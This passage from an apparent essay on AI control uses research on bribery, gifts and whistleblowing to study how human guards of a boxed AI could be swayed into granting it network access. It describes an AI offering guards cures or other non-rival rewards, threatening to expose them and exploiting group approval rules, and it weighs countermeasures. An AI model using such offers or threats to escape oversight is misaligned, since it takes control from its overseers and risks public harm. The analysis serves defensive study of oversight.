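The researchers told some advisers about the commission before they evaluated the investments and told others afterwards. Those who knew beforehand were more likely to give biased advice. Both groups could earn the same commission, so money alone can't explain the difference. An adviser who already knows which investment pays her can overrate its strengths, underrate its risks, and recommend it with a clear conscience. If she finds out only after judging it to be worse, she has to go against her own opinion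 to earn the commission.

This kind of self-deception needs *discretion*, the freedom to decide by personal judgement. An adviser can't easily talk herself into recommending an investment that is plainly worse. Silvia Saccardo, one of the researchers, has suggested telling financial advisers about their commissions later and leaving less room for ambiguity in their judgements, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

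A laboratory could apply both suggestions to the reviewer with little effort. It could have him record his verdict on the network request before he reads anything else the system has written. It could also replace the question "Is this connection safe enough?" with a list of conditions that the request either meets or fails.

But they would do less against a guard who knowingly favors the system. In Munich, half the decision makers bought a product after a gift even though it was clearly worth 6 tokens less. They had learned of the gift before they saw the products, so the experiment doesn't show whether seeing the products first would have helped. That order also protects a guard only from rewards he hasn't received yet. The reviewer whose daughter recovered last month already knows what he owes the system when this month's request arrives.

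### Meals for doctors

The main evidence from outside the laboratory comes from drug companies' payments to doctors. Doctors choose drugs for patients, who can rarely judge the choice. The companies give doctors meals, travel and fees, usually without stating any condition.

*Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (DeJong et al., 2016) linked US records of these payments to prescriptions in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. It covered four brand-name drugs that had cheaper alternatives. About 95% of the payments were meals, which cost less than $20 on average. Doctors who received even one meal prescribed the promoted drug more often than those who received none. Their odds of choosing it over the alternatives were 18% higher for rosuvastatin, which lowers cholesterol, and more than twice as high for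 the antidepressant desvenlafaxine. Doctors who had more meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed the drugs at still higher rates.

This is a correlation, and at least three explanations besides a feeling of obligation fit it. Sales representatives choose whom to invite, and may prefer doctors who already like the drug. The meal comes with a sales talk, so doctors may learn something useful about the drug. They may also hope for another invitation.

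More correlational studies don't solve this problem. *Are Financial Payments From the Pharmaceutical Industry Associated With Physician Prescribing?* (Mitchell et al., 2021) reviewed 36 studies. Thirty found a link between payments and prescribing in every analysis, and six had mixed results. A coincidence is very unlikely, but the link could recur across studies because companies seek out doctors who already favor their drugs.

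Newer work addresses that objection better. Carey, Lieber and Miller (2021), in *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D*, compared each doctor's prescribing of a drug before and after a payment and found that doctors prescribed more of it in the months just after. Before the payment, their prescribing had followed the same trend as unpaid doctors', so the companies hadn't simply picked doctors whose prescribing was already rising. Newham and Valente (2024) likewise estimate in *The Cost of Influence* that payments cause doctors to prescribe more brand-name drugs.

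The effect on patients seems to have been small. In Carey, Lieber and Miller's study, paid doctors moved to slightly less effective drugs, but the difference was probably too small to matter medically. When a drug lost its patent, they switched patients to the cheap generic version as quickly as unpaid doctors did. Apparently, a $20 meal sways a doctor's choice between similar drugs but doesn't make her reckless. That choice is more like a guard's decision between nearly equal options than a decision to release a system she knows to be dangerous.

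None of these studies can separate the effect of the meal from that of the sales talk or the hope of another meal. Malmendier and Schmidt's experiment can isolate the gift's effect because it involves no sales talk and no prospect of future gifts, but it studies an hour of decisions about tokens rather than a doctor's career. Because each kind of evidence makes up for the other's main weakness, together they make a good case that small unconditional gifts influence professionals, although how much of the influence on doctors comes from reciprocity remains unknown.

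#### What happened when hospitals restricted gifts

*Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin and colleagues, 2017) examined 19 US teaching hospitals that limited gifts and visits from drug sales representatives. Promoted drugs had an average market share of 19.3% before the restrictions. Afterward, their share fell by 1.67 percentage points, or roughly a twelfth, compared with other doctors' prescribing.

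The change was clearest at hospitals that restricted both gifts and visits and had a way to enforce the rules. Because most of the hospitals reduced sales visits along with gifts, the study can't show how much a ban on gifts alone would achieve. Still, this evidence is better than any for disclosure. According to AEA, Klaus Schmidt also favours abolishing gifts in certain fields, and a note on his website asks his students not to send him any.

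### Where service ends and a gift begins

Schmidt can do without his students' fruit baskets, but a laboratory can't ban benefits from a question-answering AI, because it built the AI to provide them. A chemist who asks for a better catalyst and gets one has received something valuable that may well help her career, though nobody would call it a gift.

Unlike the catalyst, the added treatment for the reviewer's daughter benefits him personally, and no one asked for it on the laboratory's behalf. When both are true, the laboratory can safely call the benefit a gift. Cases in between are harder. If the reviewer himself asked the system he is supposed to be guarding about his daughter's illness, he would have requested the benefit but would be just as indebted for it. The laboratory can therefore judge better by who benefits than by who asked.

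A guard also can't turn down this kind of gift the way a doctor can decline a lunch. Once the reviewer has read the formula, he knows it, and no rule could decently require him to let his daughter go without it. The decision makers in Munich couldn't refuse their two tokens either. A ban has to work before the reviewer reads the answer, by having someone else remove whatever the question didn't call for.

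Ordinary answers probably create little sense of debt. In Malmendier and Schmidt's model, a benefit strengthens the recipient's bond with the giver only if it exceeds what the recipient expected, and a chemist expects a question-answering AI to answer her questions. If the system adds something helpful to every answer, its readers will soon expect the extra help and feel less grateful for it, but they may resent losing it.

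An AI that is routinely useful is more likely to make a guard dependent than grateful. A guard who relies on the system for her own work stands to lose its help whenever she reports it, even if it has only ever given her ordinary answers. Banning gifts doesn't prevent this dependence. The laboratory would have to choose guards who don't use the system themselves, and accept that they will understand it less well.

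A workable rule is that a guard must report anything from the system that benefits him or his family, whether or not he asked for it and whether or not it came with a condition. The laboratory should then have a colleague who has received nothing take over his decisions about the system. It may not find such a colleague if the gift is a medical treatment that would also cure the colleague's child, or a million other children.

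## Rewards that would help other people or the guard's employer

A laboratory worried about bribery might look for guards who care little about money and a great deal about other people. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), an early paper on oracle AI, that such guards could still give in. They wrote that "genuine altruism is no defence", because a system can offer a world without disease or poverty. An altruistic guard may find a cure for a million strangers much harder to refuse than $10 million for herself.

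Helping strangers needn't take the system more work than helping the guard. A drug formula is a *non-rival good*, which one person can use without leaving less for others, so the same formula can treat one child or a million. A guard who opens the connection to get a cure for strangers breaks the same duty as one who takes a bribe, though strictly speaking the cure isn't a bribe because she receives nothing herself.

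In Ortner and Chassang's model, a guard accepts a bribe *τ* if it exceeds *qw* + *η*, her expected loss from dismissal plus her moral cost. Her conscience counts only against the deal. When the reward also helps other people, her conscience pulls both ways, and the condition becomes:

*τ* + *B* > *qw* + *η*

Here *B* is the value the guard places on the help other people would get. A laboratory that selects selfless guards gets people who care less about *τ* and probably have a higher *η*, but it also raises *B*, so an offer that contains nothing for the guard can still succeed.

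### Cheating that benefits someone else

Psychologists have measured how readily people cheat when somebody else gains from it. Wiltermuth (2011), in *Cheating more when the spoils are split*, gave 262 people nine scrambled words online and paid them for each one they said they had solved. They had to solve the words in order, and the third could only be unscrambled as "taguan", a kind of flying squirrel. None of the 30 people in an earlier trial had solved it, so almost anyone who claimed to have done so was cheating.

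| Payment for each word | Share who claimed the third word |
|---|---|
| $1 to the participant | 27% |
| $2 to the participant | 22% |
| $1 to the participant and $1 to a friend | 43% |
| $1 to the participant and $1 to a stranger | 37% |
| $2 to a stranger only | 16% |

People cheated most when they shared the gain, even with a stranger. The gap between sharing with a stranger and keeping the whole $2 was 14 percentage points, which was only just statistically significant. Generosity doesn't fully explain the pattern, since participants said they would rather have an extra dollar themselves than see a friend get it. Wiltermuth thinks sharing gives people an excuse to cheat. He found something similar when he asked people to imagine running Ponzi's scheme. About 34% would have taken on new investors if the earlier investors shared the money, compared with 18% if the participants kept it all.

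The bottom row, which comes closest to the selfless guard, shows the least cheating, so a laboratory gains something by removing a guard's personal stake. The reviewer is in a worse position, because a drug that cures his daughter and a million other children gives him both a personal reward and an excuse for taking it.

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, studied pairs who could cheat together. The first player rolled a die in private and reported a number. The second player saw the report, then privately rolled a die and reported a number. If the numbers matched, each player received that many euros; otherwise, neither received anything. Honest players would match in 16.7% of rounds on average. The 20 pairs reported matches in 81.5% of rounds, and half of the second players claimed a match in all 20 rounds. People who played both roles alone reported matches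 in 55% of rounds.

In another version, the second player earned €1 a round whatever happened, so a false match helped only the partner. Matches fell to 41.5% of rounds, and the excess over the honest rate fell from about 65 percentage points to about 25. Roughly two-fifths of the false matches remained even though the second player gained nothing from them. A guard on a fixed salary, with nothing to gain personally, may be similarly tempted to help someone else.

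The reported effect in a third set of experiments is even larger but deserves much less weight. According to Gino, Ayal and Ariely's *Self-Serving Altruism?* (2013), 56% of students overstated their results on a number puzzle when a stranger also gained, compared with 28% and 23% when only they did. The cheaters who shared the gain also reported less guilt. But according to Many Co-Authors' *Paper #90* (2023), neither of Gino's co-authors ever had the raw data, and no data are available to reproduce the results. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. Ayal points out that other laboratories have also found more cheating when it helps others, so the general finding doesn't depend on this paper.

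*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) provides the broadest evidence, combining 87,771 decisions by 10,923 people in 21 tasks. In each task, a group could lie to increase its pay without being punished. People lied more when the payoffs were higher, when their partners lied more, and as the task went on. Group size made no reliable difference, but most groups had only two or three members, so the result can't show whether a million beneficiaries tempt people more than one does.

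Groups lied less when their lies harmed outsiders, such as a charity that would otherwise have received the money, but harm to bystanders had no apparent effect in the Bonn bribery game. Leib suggests in Scientific American that organisations may reduce dishonesty by making its harm more prominent. That is worth trying with guards, but the evidence is mixed, and comparisons across such different tasks are unreliable. In *Meaningless Means #3*, Joe, Leif and Uri (2023) criticised another meta-analysis of dishonesty for this reason, arguing that even experiments with private coin flips can differ too much to average.

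Cheating for others may also make people more likely to cheat for themselves later. In *A Spillover Effect of Altruistic Cheating*, Halevy, Hochman and colleagues found that people who first cheated to help someone else later cheated more for themselves than people whose first cheating was selfish. A guard who once bent a rule to help patients could therefore be less reliable the next time, even if the patients recovered.

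### A million lives against eight billion

The participants in these experiments cheated for a few dollars, but a guard might have to weigh lives on both sides. Suppose a disease kills a million people a year, and the system will supply a cure as soon as she opens the network connection. The laboratory wants to spend a year vetting the connection first. Fully checking the cure would also take years, but suppose she believes it works. If she opens the connection today, she saves the million people who would otherwise die during that year. If the release goes wrong, it kills all 8 billion people alive.

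Let *p* be the probability of that disaster. The expected number of deaths from opening the connection is 8 billion × *p*, which equals the number of lives saved when:

*p* = 1,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.000125 = 0.0125%

This break-even risk is one chance in 8,000. Above it, refusing saves more lives on average, and below it, accepting does.

| Probability that release kills everyone | Expected deaths from release | Choice that saves more lives on average |
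|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | Refuse |
| 0.1% | 8 million | Refuse |
| 0.0125% | 1 million | Neither |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | Accept |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | Accept |

The calculation assumes that a year of vetting would remove the whole risk. If vetting would remove only part of it, *p* is the part removed. If the laboratory learned nothing in that year and then opened the connection anyway, the delay would have let a million people die without reducing the risk.

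The right choice changes somewhere between a 0.1% and a 0.01% chance of disaster, and the guard has no way to tell those two probabilities apart. Engineers can estimate small failure rates by running many trials, but she has watched no releases, and the first disaster would kill her. To be 95% confident that fewer than one release in 8,000 ends in disaster, she would need to watch about 24,000 releases without a disaster.

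She must therefore rely on argument, and the system can dispute her estimate. It only has to convince her that the danger is below one in 8,000. If it argues better than she does, she learns little about the danger by losing the argument.

The terms of the offer are better evidence. Under the earlier illustrative figures, a system that withholds a finished answer until it gets a concession has about a 53% chance of being hostile. Even if only one hostile release in 1,000 killed everyone, releasing this system would carry about a 0.053% risk of doing so, four times the break-even level. A guard who accepts those figures should refuse. But nobody has measured them either, and the system could offer an innocent explanation for its terms.

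Caring more about strangers doesn't change the break-even risk. If the guard gives each stranger's life a weight *a* relative to her own, the lives saved count for *a* × 1,000,000 and the expected deaths for *a* × *p* × 8 billion, so *a* cancels. Caring more about strangers does make her job matter less to her compared with their lives.

Suppose the guard values her own life at $10 million, stands to lose $20,000 on average by accepting, and believes that *p* is 0.01%. She estimates that accepting would save a net 200,000 lives. If she gives each stranger one billionth of the weight she gives herself, those lives are worth $2,000 to her, and she refuses in order to protect her job. If she gives each one a millionth, they are worth $2 million, and she accepts.

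At a *p* of 1%, both versions of this guard refuse, and the more caring one has a much stronger reason to. The claim that altruism is "no defence" therefore goes a little too far. Altruism is a good defence when the guard thinks the danger is substantial, but it becomes a weakness if the guard has come to believe the danger is tiny.

### The cost of waiting

A guard who refuses the AI's offer is still responsible for the consequences. If the cure works and the connection would have been safe, people die because she kept it closed. The families of the dead would have good reason to ask why she put caution ahead of saving them.

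In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes a general case for counting such deaths. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and an AI far more capable than humans might prevent many of them. He compares developing it to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

His simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 years. With a probability *x* that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it increases life expectancy if:

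(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 97%

If success added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

Bostrom's 97% is nearly 8,000 times the guard's 0.0125%, although both calculations include only people now alive. Bostrom assumes that every survivor gains more than a thousand extra years of life and that the alternative is never to build the technology. The guard counts one year's deaths from one disease and assumes that the laboratory could open the connection a year later. Someone could therefore get the answer they wanted by choosing the comparison.

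A larger promised benefit also justifies a larger risk, even though the guard is less able to check the promise. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year. If the system could prevent all of those deaths, the break-even risk for a one-year wait would rise from 0.0125% to about 0.78%.

Bostrom's more detailed models allow for a delay in which researchers make the AI safer. In these models, launching at once is usually best if the initial risk is low, while a higher risk usually justifies waiting, though rarely for more than a few years. For many parameter settings, the best strategy is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. A year of vetting before the connection opens is that kind of pause, so his argument gives the guard less support for accepting than the 97% suggests. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than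 good.

The simple model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* measures average years of life, and critics dispute that choice. By this measure, it would also be right to kill 97% of people for certain if the remaining 3% could then live 1,400 years each, which very few people would accept. In the paper's online discussion, a reader objected that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. A reply conceded that concern for children favours a longer wait, but pointed out that concern for ageing parents favours a shorter one.

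Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* supports faster AI development. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls this support abhorrent in present circumstances, though he is 58 and would himself lose out from a long delay. Bostrom leaves out future generations, and counting their interests would make extinction much worse. In the forum version of his paper, he says that a full judgement about timing would have to include other important factors.

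Other researchers want to wait far longer than the guard's year. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed that the world delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If superintelligence could prevent every death, about 620 million people would die because of a ten-year delay, so the delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by almost 8 percentage points to save more lives than were lost. That is plausible if the risk starts high and the researchers use the time well, but nobody knows whether either is true.

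### Who should weigh the lives

Governments, scientists and the public can argue openly about such trade-offs. A guard who opens the connection on her own decides for everyone, after hearing mainly from the system that would be connected. Her duty is to report the offer so that the laboratory can weigh the lives at stake. The laboratory could then seek other advice, try to develop the cure without the system's help, or change the terms.

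A guard may also have personal reasons to accept risks that are unreasonable for everyone else. Suppose the reviewer has a family of four and his daughter will certainly die without the drug. Three of them survive if he refuses, and an expected 4 × (1 − *p*) survive if he accepts, so accepting is better for his family whenever *p* is below 25%. That is 2,000 times the break-even risk for the public in the earlier example. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should.

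Passing the decision to the laboratory also leads to deaths if it causes a delay. A disease that kills a million people a year kills about 19,000 in a week. But a week of consultation is justified if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about one in 417,000, and even a modest chance that a colleague will notice a serious problem is enough to justify it.

The laboratory's directors may still decide badly, for example by withholding a good cure out of excessive caution or to avoid embarrassment. A guard who believes this has a strong reason to take the matter to a regulator or the public, and her employer should protect her if she does. But it doesn't justify opening the connection in secret, which would take the decision away from the regulator and the public as well.

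### When the employer gains from the breach

This defence fails if the laboratory itself benefits from a bad decision. Volkswagen's engineers worked together to manipulate emissions tests so that the company's cars appeared to meet American standards. Leib and colleagues cite an estimate that the extra pollution on US roads caused 59 early deaths and $450 million of damage. An employer that profits from such a breach has little reason to look for it, so its guards risk little by staying silent and might lose their jobs if they report it.

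A question-answering system can reward its developer without offering anyone a secret deal. Customers pay for useful answers, and the developer keeps earning money as long as it leaves the system running. This trade is normally open and benefits both sides. But the developer also has a duty to the public, which would bear much of the harm from a dangerous system. If a test casts doubt on the system's safety, the developer is in the same position as a guard who is offered a reward for a concession, because it keeps its revenue by leaving the system running.

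OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was approaching $70 billion in late September 2026, according to unnamed sources cited in Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. If that is right, the company takes in about $190 million a day. It wouldn't lose all of this by withdrawing one model, since many customers would switch to its other models, and revenue isn't profit. Even so, taking a model offline for a few weeks could cost the company far more than any salary or bonus it pays a guard.

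Developers sometimes give up revenue for safety. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The same month, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

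These decisions show that companies sometimes put other concerns ahead of revenue. But they were easier than switching off a model that people already use. GPT-6.1 Astra had no paying customers, and OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun to release that month. Test results also gave the company a clear reason to stop. The developer of a hostile system that behaved well in tests would have no such reason, and the system's usefulness would make it expensive to act on any remaining doubts.

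OpenAI learned in 2025 how hard it can be to withdraw a popular model. When it launched GPT-5 that August, it removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend or companion. Within about a day, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said paying subscribers would be able to use GPT-4o again.

Users campaigned to keep GPT-4o, without any request from the model, because they valued what it gave them. Their subscriptions gave OpenAI a financial reason to listen. They did nothing wrong by asking to keep a product they liked, but users may value a quality that developers consider a fault. In April 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering.

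The campaign is weak evidence about how a developer would respond in an emergency. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o as part of a product change, so restoring it did not require reversing a decision to shut the model down for safety. The restoration was also temporary. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

The pressure would be much greater if patients depended on a system for treatment. A developer can reduce it by making sure patients don't need the system to stay online. Once a drug's formula is public, manufacturers can keep making the drug after the developer switches the AI off. A system that adjusts each patient's dose every morning is much harder to switch off, so the developer should have another way to set doses before any patient relies on the system.

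## Dividing the decision among guards and outside auditors

So far the reviewer has been able to open the network connection by himself. Suppose the laboratory instead gives that power to a group of five guards, each of whom would accept a particular offer with probability 10%. The danger then depends on how many of them have to agree.

Suppose five guards decide independently, and each has a 10% chance of agreeing to open the connection. If any one guard can open it, it stays closed only when all five refuse, so the risk is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If all five have to approve, the risk is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

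| Approvals needed | Risk if the guards decide independently | Risk if they all respond alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 10% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 10% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 10% |

The right-hand column assumes that whatever persuades one guard persuades the others. Under that assumption, requiring approval from five guards is no safer than requiring it from one.

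Real guards would fall somewhere between the two columns, and even a little similarity among them can greatly increase the risk. Suppose that 99% of offers affect the guards independently and 1% affect them all in the same way. If all five must approve, the risk is 0.01 × 10% plus a negligible amount, or about 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times the risk with full independence. A laboratory that requires unanimity should therefore worry mostly about offers that appeal to every guard.

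### The most optimistic guard decides

Adding guards makes the laboratory less safe if each can act alone. With 20 such guards, the risk rises from 41% to 88%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse*. When several well-meaning people can each take the same action alone, the person who most overestimates its value decides for all of them.

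This can happen even if none of the guards is greedy. In the earlier example, opening the connection a year early to obtain a cure saved lives on average only if the risk of disaster was below 0.0125%. Suppose five conscientious guards estimate that risk at 1%, 0.5%, 0.1%, 0.05% and 0.01%. Four would refuse. The fifth would open the connection because her estimate is the lowest, which is a reason to suspect that it is too low.

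If every guard has a veto, the most pessimistic one decides. If each of five guards independently rejects a safe and useful request 10% of the time, at least one will block it 41% of the time. A laboratory can usually accept this because it can reconsider a refusal, whereas a release may be irreversible.

The same reasoning favours having several guards read the answers when the AI is bargaining for silence. If five guards have seen the same suspicious answer and any of them can report it, the AI needs all five to keep quiet. So a laboratory should let any one guard stop a release or report misconduct, but require all of them to approve a release. It shouldn't let the group vote on whether a member may report.

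### One cure for five guards

A briber who pays in cash has to pay every guard he needs. The guard in the earlier example, who had no moral objection to taking a bribe, would accept anything over $20,000. Bribing five guards like her would cost just over $100,000, and bribing fifty would cost just over $1 million. If he needs enough guards, the bribes cost more than the concession is worth.

Adding guards doesn't increase what the system spends on a non-rival reward such as a drug formula, because it has to find the formula only once. In the two-move game, the concession was worth 100 to the system. If it had to spend 1 on a separate reward for each guard, 100 guards would use up the whole gain. If they all want the same formula, it spends 1 in total.

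A single offer can win over all the guards only if they all want it. A treatment for one girl's rare disease tempts her father and perhaps nobody else, so the system would have to find something different for each of his colleagues. A treatment for heart disease or ageing would tempt many more people, and a cure for a million strangers would tempt any guard who cares about strangers. A laboratory that hires five people for their selflessness therefore makes it easier to find one offer that suits them all. The laboratory would do better to choose guards who differ in what they value and how they judge evidence.

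Requiring unanimity also puts each guard in an uncomfortable position, because she and her colleagues know that her refusal alone would deny everyone the cure. If three approvals out of five were enough, a guard who was afraid of being caught could refuse and hope that three colleagues would get her the cure anyway.

### When two officials decide together

Governments and companies often require at least two people to approve a sensitive decision, a rule known as the four-eyes principle. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested the rule with 192 participants in Munich and found that it increased corruption.

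In each of ten rounds, a client could send an official up to 12 units of the experiment's currency, which the experimenters tripled. If the official accepted, she could do the client a favour worth 16 units at a cost of 4 to herself. The favour took 24 units from the public, represented by four other participants or by a donation to Doctors without Borders. Each client had the same official throughout.

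In some versions, two officials had to decide jointly. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, each learned the other's choice and they chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange text messages for one minute. If they didn't agree by then, the honest choice prevailed, so each official had a veto.

| Version | Rounds in which the corrupt deal succeeded | Average bribe offered |
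|---|---|---|
| One official | 25% | 3.18 |
| Two officials who each receive the full bribe | 47% | 3.58 |
| Two officials who split the bribe | 42% | 4.15 |

The deal succeeded in almost half of the rounds with paired officials. If the two officials had decided independently, and each had been as corruptible as an official deciding alone, it would have succeeded in about 6% of rounds (0.25 × 0.25).

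In the middle version, the client paid once and both officials received the whole amount, much as two guards can both use one formula. Deals succeeded slightly more often than when the officials had to split the payment, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level. Clients also sent larger bribes to officials who had to split them, which may have hidden part of the effect. The experiment therefore gives only weak support to the idea that non-rival rewards are harder to guard against.

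According to records of how the officials reached their decisions, both favoured the deal from the start in 24% of rounds with the full bribe. They disagreed at first in another 32%, and in nearly three-quarters of those rounds the honest official gave way. If their first choices had been final, the deal would have succeeded about as often as with a single official. Instead, it succeeded twice as often. Even the 24% is far above 6%, partly because both officials saw the same bribe.

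Of the 132 statements Schikora counted in the messages, 56% argued for keeping the client's money coming in future rounds, usually by granting the favour and sometimes by refusing it until he paid more. Only 12% mentioned the harm to others. A message in favour of the deal followed more than three-quarters of those mentions, and 82% of those conversations ended with the favour being granted.

The size of the bribe also affected pairs more than single officials. In Schikora's statistical model, a bribe of 3 succeeded about 20% of the time with one official and 17% of the time with two who each received the full amount. A bribe of 9 succeeded 64% of the time with one official and 89% with two. If a second official makes small bribes less likely to succeed but large ones more likely, adding one is of little use against a system that can make very large offers.

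Another experiment had a similar result. In *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (2015), Bühren, Li and colleagues compared individuals with groups in China and Germany and found that groups were more corrupt in both countries, whether paying or taking bribes. German women were the exception and became less corrupt in groups. Lambsdorff's *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust* includes the four-eyes principle among six common anti-corruption measures that can be costly, ineffective or even counterproductive.

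Requiring two people on the briber's side to approve the payment made no difference in a single encounter but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. This can't help a laboratory much, since nobody co-signs the AI's offers, but it shows that joint decisions don't always make corruption worse.

The Munich officials turned to corruption mainly because they hoped for more bribes, and two people were better than one at seeing how to get them. That reasoning doesn't apply to a guard who expects only one offer and one irreversible release. The officials also couldn't report each other, whereas a guard can go to the director if a colleague urges her to accept a bribe. But a colleague who argues for a cure can point to the patients it would save, and that may be harder to resist than an argument about small sums of money.

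The laboratory can avoid the worst of this by having each guard record a decision in private before the guards talk to each other. When they then discuss the request, they may change a yes to a no, but not a no to a yes. That way the group still benefits if one guard has noticed a problem. If a guard who refused later learns something that answers her objection, the laboratory can submit the request again to different guards.

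### Moving guards around

Corrupt deals worked in the Bonn game because the same firm met the same official for 30 rounds. In *Staff Rotation*, Abbink (1999) reran the version with both the penalty and the harm to bystanders, but paired firms and officials at random in every round.

| | Fixed pairs | New pairs every round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
| Rounds in which the official granted the harmful favour | About 43% | 14.3% |

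With rotation, bribes fell by 44% and harmful favours by two-thirds. Officials received smaller offers and were also less likely to grant a favour in return. Firms had less reason to reward a helpful official, since they couldn't choose to deal with her again. With fixed pairs, a firm offered 3.43 talers more on average after a favour than after a refusal, and rotation reduced this difference to 1.20 talers.

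The players weren't told that they rotated within groups of three firms and three officials, so a firm met the same official about once every three rounds without knowing it. Rotation worked because the players couldn't recognise each other, so a guard who moves to another shift but keeps the same name and login might not get the same protection.

Abbink (2004) published the result as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, and later work supports it. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that when officials in both countries dealt with strangers, they were less likely to return a bribe and more often kept the money and did nothing for it. German firms expected this and offered bribes less often. In a variant where officials had to commit to either returning a bribe or reporting it, rotation reduced the share of bribes that officials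 accepted but not the share of firms that offered them.

This is the most encouraging evidence in the section, but it applies to only one kind of bargain. Rotating guards stops a guard and the system from building trust through a long series of small exchanges. It is much less effective against a system that can give each new guard a cure for a disease until one of them does something for it in return.

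In Abbink's experiment both sides kept changing partners, but here every guard deals with the same system, and guards talk to each other. If the last three guards each received something valuable, the fourth may expect the same before reading a single answer. Rotation also has drawbacks that the experiment left out. New guards need training, and they know less about how the system normally behaves, so they are less likely to notice an unusual answer.

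### Reporting as a threat

Laboratories want guards to report corrupt offers. Experiments on whistleblowing have given conflicting results, depending on who can report whom and what the person reporting has to give up.

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing good and bad Whistle-blowers to the Lab*, ran a game in which a client needed a permit. The client could apply honestly, offer a bribe for special treatment or stay out of the market. An official who received an honest application could approve it or demand a bribe. The 102 participants played in fixed pairs for ten rounds, under one of three rules:

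- Nobody could report anything.
- Either side could report the other, and both then lost whatever the corrupt deal had brought them.
- Either side could report, but an official who reported a bribe kept the money, less a small fixed cost.

| Rule | Corrupt deals per ten rounds | Honest permits per ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No reporting | 2.83 | 1.75 |
| Reporting, with losses for both sides | 3.57 | 3.48 |
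| Reporting, with leniency for the official | 2.37 | 3.39 |

There were more corrupt deals when reporting was possible and caused losses for both sides. An official who had taken a bribe had to fear that a cheated client would report her and destroy her gains, so she had more reason to deliver the favour. Bribed officials granted it 71% of the time under this rule, compared with 43% when nobody could report. Schikora says that Lambsdorff and Frank, as well as an experiment Abbink published in 2006, also found more successful corruption when players could blow the whistle. In Clausthal, some cheated businesspeople took revenge at their own expense, which shows that the threat is believable.

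With leniency, an official could take the money and report the bribe without risking revenge, so the share of favours fell back to 43%. Both kinds of reporting roughly doubled the number of honest permits, because clients could now report a greedy official's demand. The share of clients who stayed out of the market fell from 23% to 5% or less.

The three rules were tested on only 12, 21 and 18 pairs. The differences in corrupt deals between the middle rule and the other two were significant only at the 10% level. It is uncertain whether leniency made corruption rarer than having no reporting at all, but the effect on honest permits was much clearer.

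The system could likewise threaten to expose a guard who accepted a cure and then left the connection closed. The director could remove the threat by ignoring everything the system says about guards, but would then miss true accusations. Leniency for a guard who reports the deal before the system does avoids that loss, because the director would already know about the deal when the system made its accusation.

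The leniency has to include keeping the cure, since a guard who expects to lose her daughter's medicine by reporting will stay silent. In the two-move game, a guard who grants the concession ends up with 6, while one who reports the offer and keeps the reward has 10, less the trouble of reporting. Guards might abuse this by asking the system for rewards they plan to report, so the leniency should cover only rewards that a guard didn't request.

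### Penalties for one side only

Kaushik Basu, then chief economic adviser to India's finance ministry, proposed a different one-sided rule in 2011 for *harassment bribes*, which people pay to get something they are already entitled to. Ghana's police, for example, took such payments from truck drivers whose papers were in order. When the law punishes both sides, the driver who paid has as much reason to keep quiet as the officer. Basu suggested making it legal to pay such a bribe while still punishing whoever takes it. The driver could then report the officer and get the money back, and an officer who foresaw this might not ask for a bribe.

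Klaus Abbink and three colleagues tested the idea in *Letting the briber go free* (2014). They found that it could reduce corrupt demands, but it worked less well when the payer had little to gain by reporting and when officials could retaliate.

Basu's rule doesn't fit the reviewer's case. It protects a victim who pays under pressure for something that is rightfully his. The system isn't entitled to network access, and the guard doesn't extort anything from it. Both gain from the deal, and the laboratory loses. Punishing only the guard would also give the system the leverage described above, since it could report her without being punished itself.

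The reasoning behind the proposal carries over. Penalizing only one of two partners gives the other a reason to talk, whereas penalizing both equally gives them both a reason to keep the secret. A laboratory should want the guard to be the one who talks, so it needs a rule closer to Schikora's third than to Basu's.

### Protecting guards who report

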